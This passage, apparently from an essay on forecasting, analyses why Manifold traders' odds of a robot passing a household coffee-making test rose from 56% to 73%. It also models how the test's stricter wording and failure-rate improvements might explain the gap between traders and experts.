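The question and its deadline stayed the same while Manifold's forecast rose from 56% to 73%, so wording can't explain the rise. Traders must have become more optimistic than the 17 points suggest, because six months had passed without a robot passing and less time remained. If a pass was equally likely in every month, a 56% chance over the 38 months from November 2025 to the end of 2028 implies a monthly chance of about 2.1%. Over the 32 months left in May 2026, that gives a chance of about 50%. News or new traders must then explain the rise from 50% to 73%.

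Some of the news in those months was encouraging. Physical Intelligence and Sunday both announced espresso-making robots in November 2025. But Epoch's February 2026 review found no household chore that robots were doing commercially, and a trader who had read it carefully might have bet the other way. With so few people trading, it is impossible to tell how much of the rise came from evidence and how much from a few enthusiasts joining the market.

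Wording explains part of the gap between the bettors and the experts, and the twelve-step example gives a rough idea of how much. A robot that fails at about 5.6% of steps has an even chance of success in one home (0.944¹² ≈ 50%). For an even chance in three homes in a row, it can fail at only about 1.9% (0.981³⁶ ≈ 50%). Getting from the first rate to the second takes roughly one and a half halvings. The stricter wording therefore delays a pass by about a year and a half if builders can halve the failure rate every year, or about three years if each halving takes two.

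Under these assumptions, the number of homes explains a third to two-thirds of the five years between early 2029 and 2034. A strict ban on mistakes could explain more, because the robot couldn't make up for a failed step by trying again. The pace of halving is a guess, since nobody has published one robot's failure rate at making coffee in unfamiliar homes over several years.

Other comparisons suggest that the groups really do disagree about progress. In January 2025, eight traders on Manifold gave a 92% chance of a pass before 2035, while the experts' median implies about 50%. Wording alone could explain that difference only if making coffee in three homes were much harder for a robot than making it in one. This is possible, but it fits badly with the Metaculus forecast of a reliable household robot by August 2032.

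A survey could separate the two causes by giving the same people both versions of the test, then repeating the questions a year later. Differences between the versions would show the effect of wording, and changes over the year would show the effect of evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute has already repeated a different question, about how much AI will matter to society by 2040 on a ten-point scale. In nine months, the same experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. If the institute did ask its panel about the coffee test, it could measure changes in those forecasts by repeating the question.
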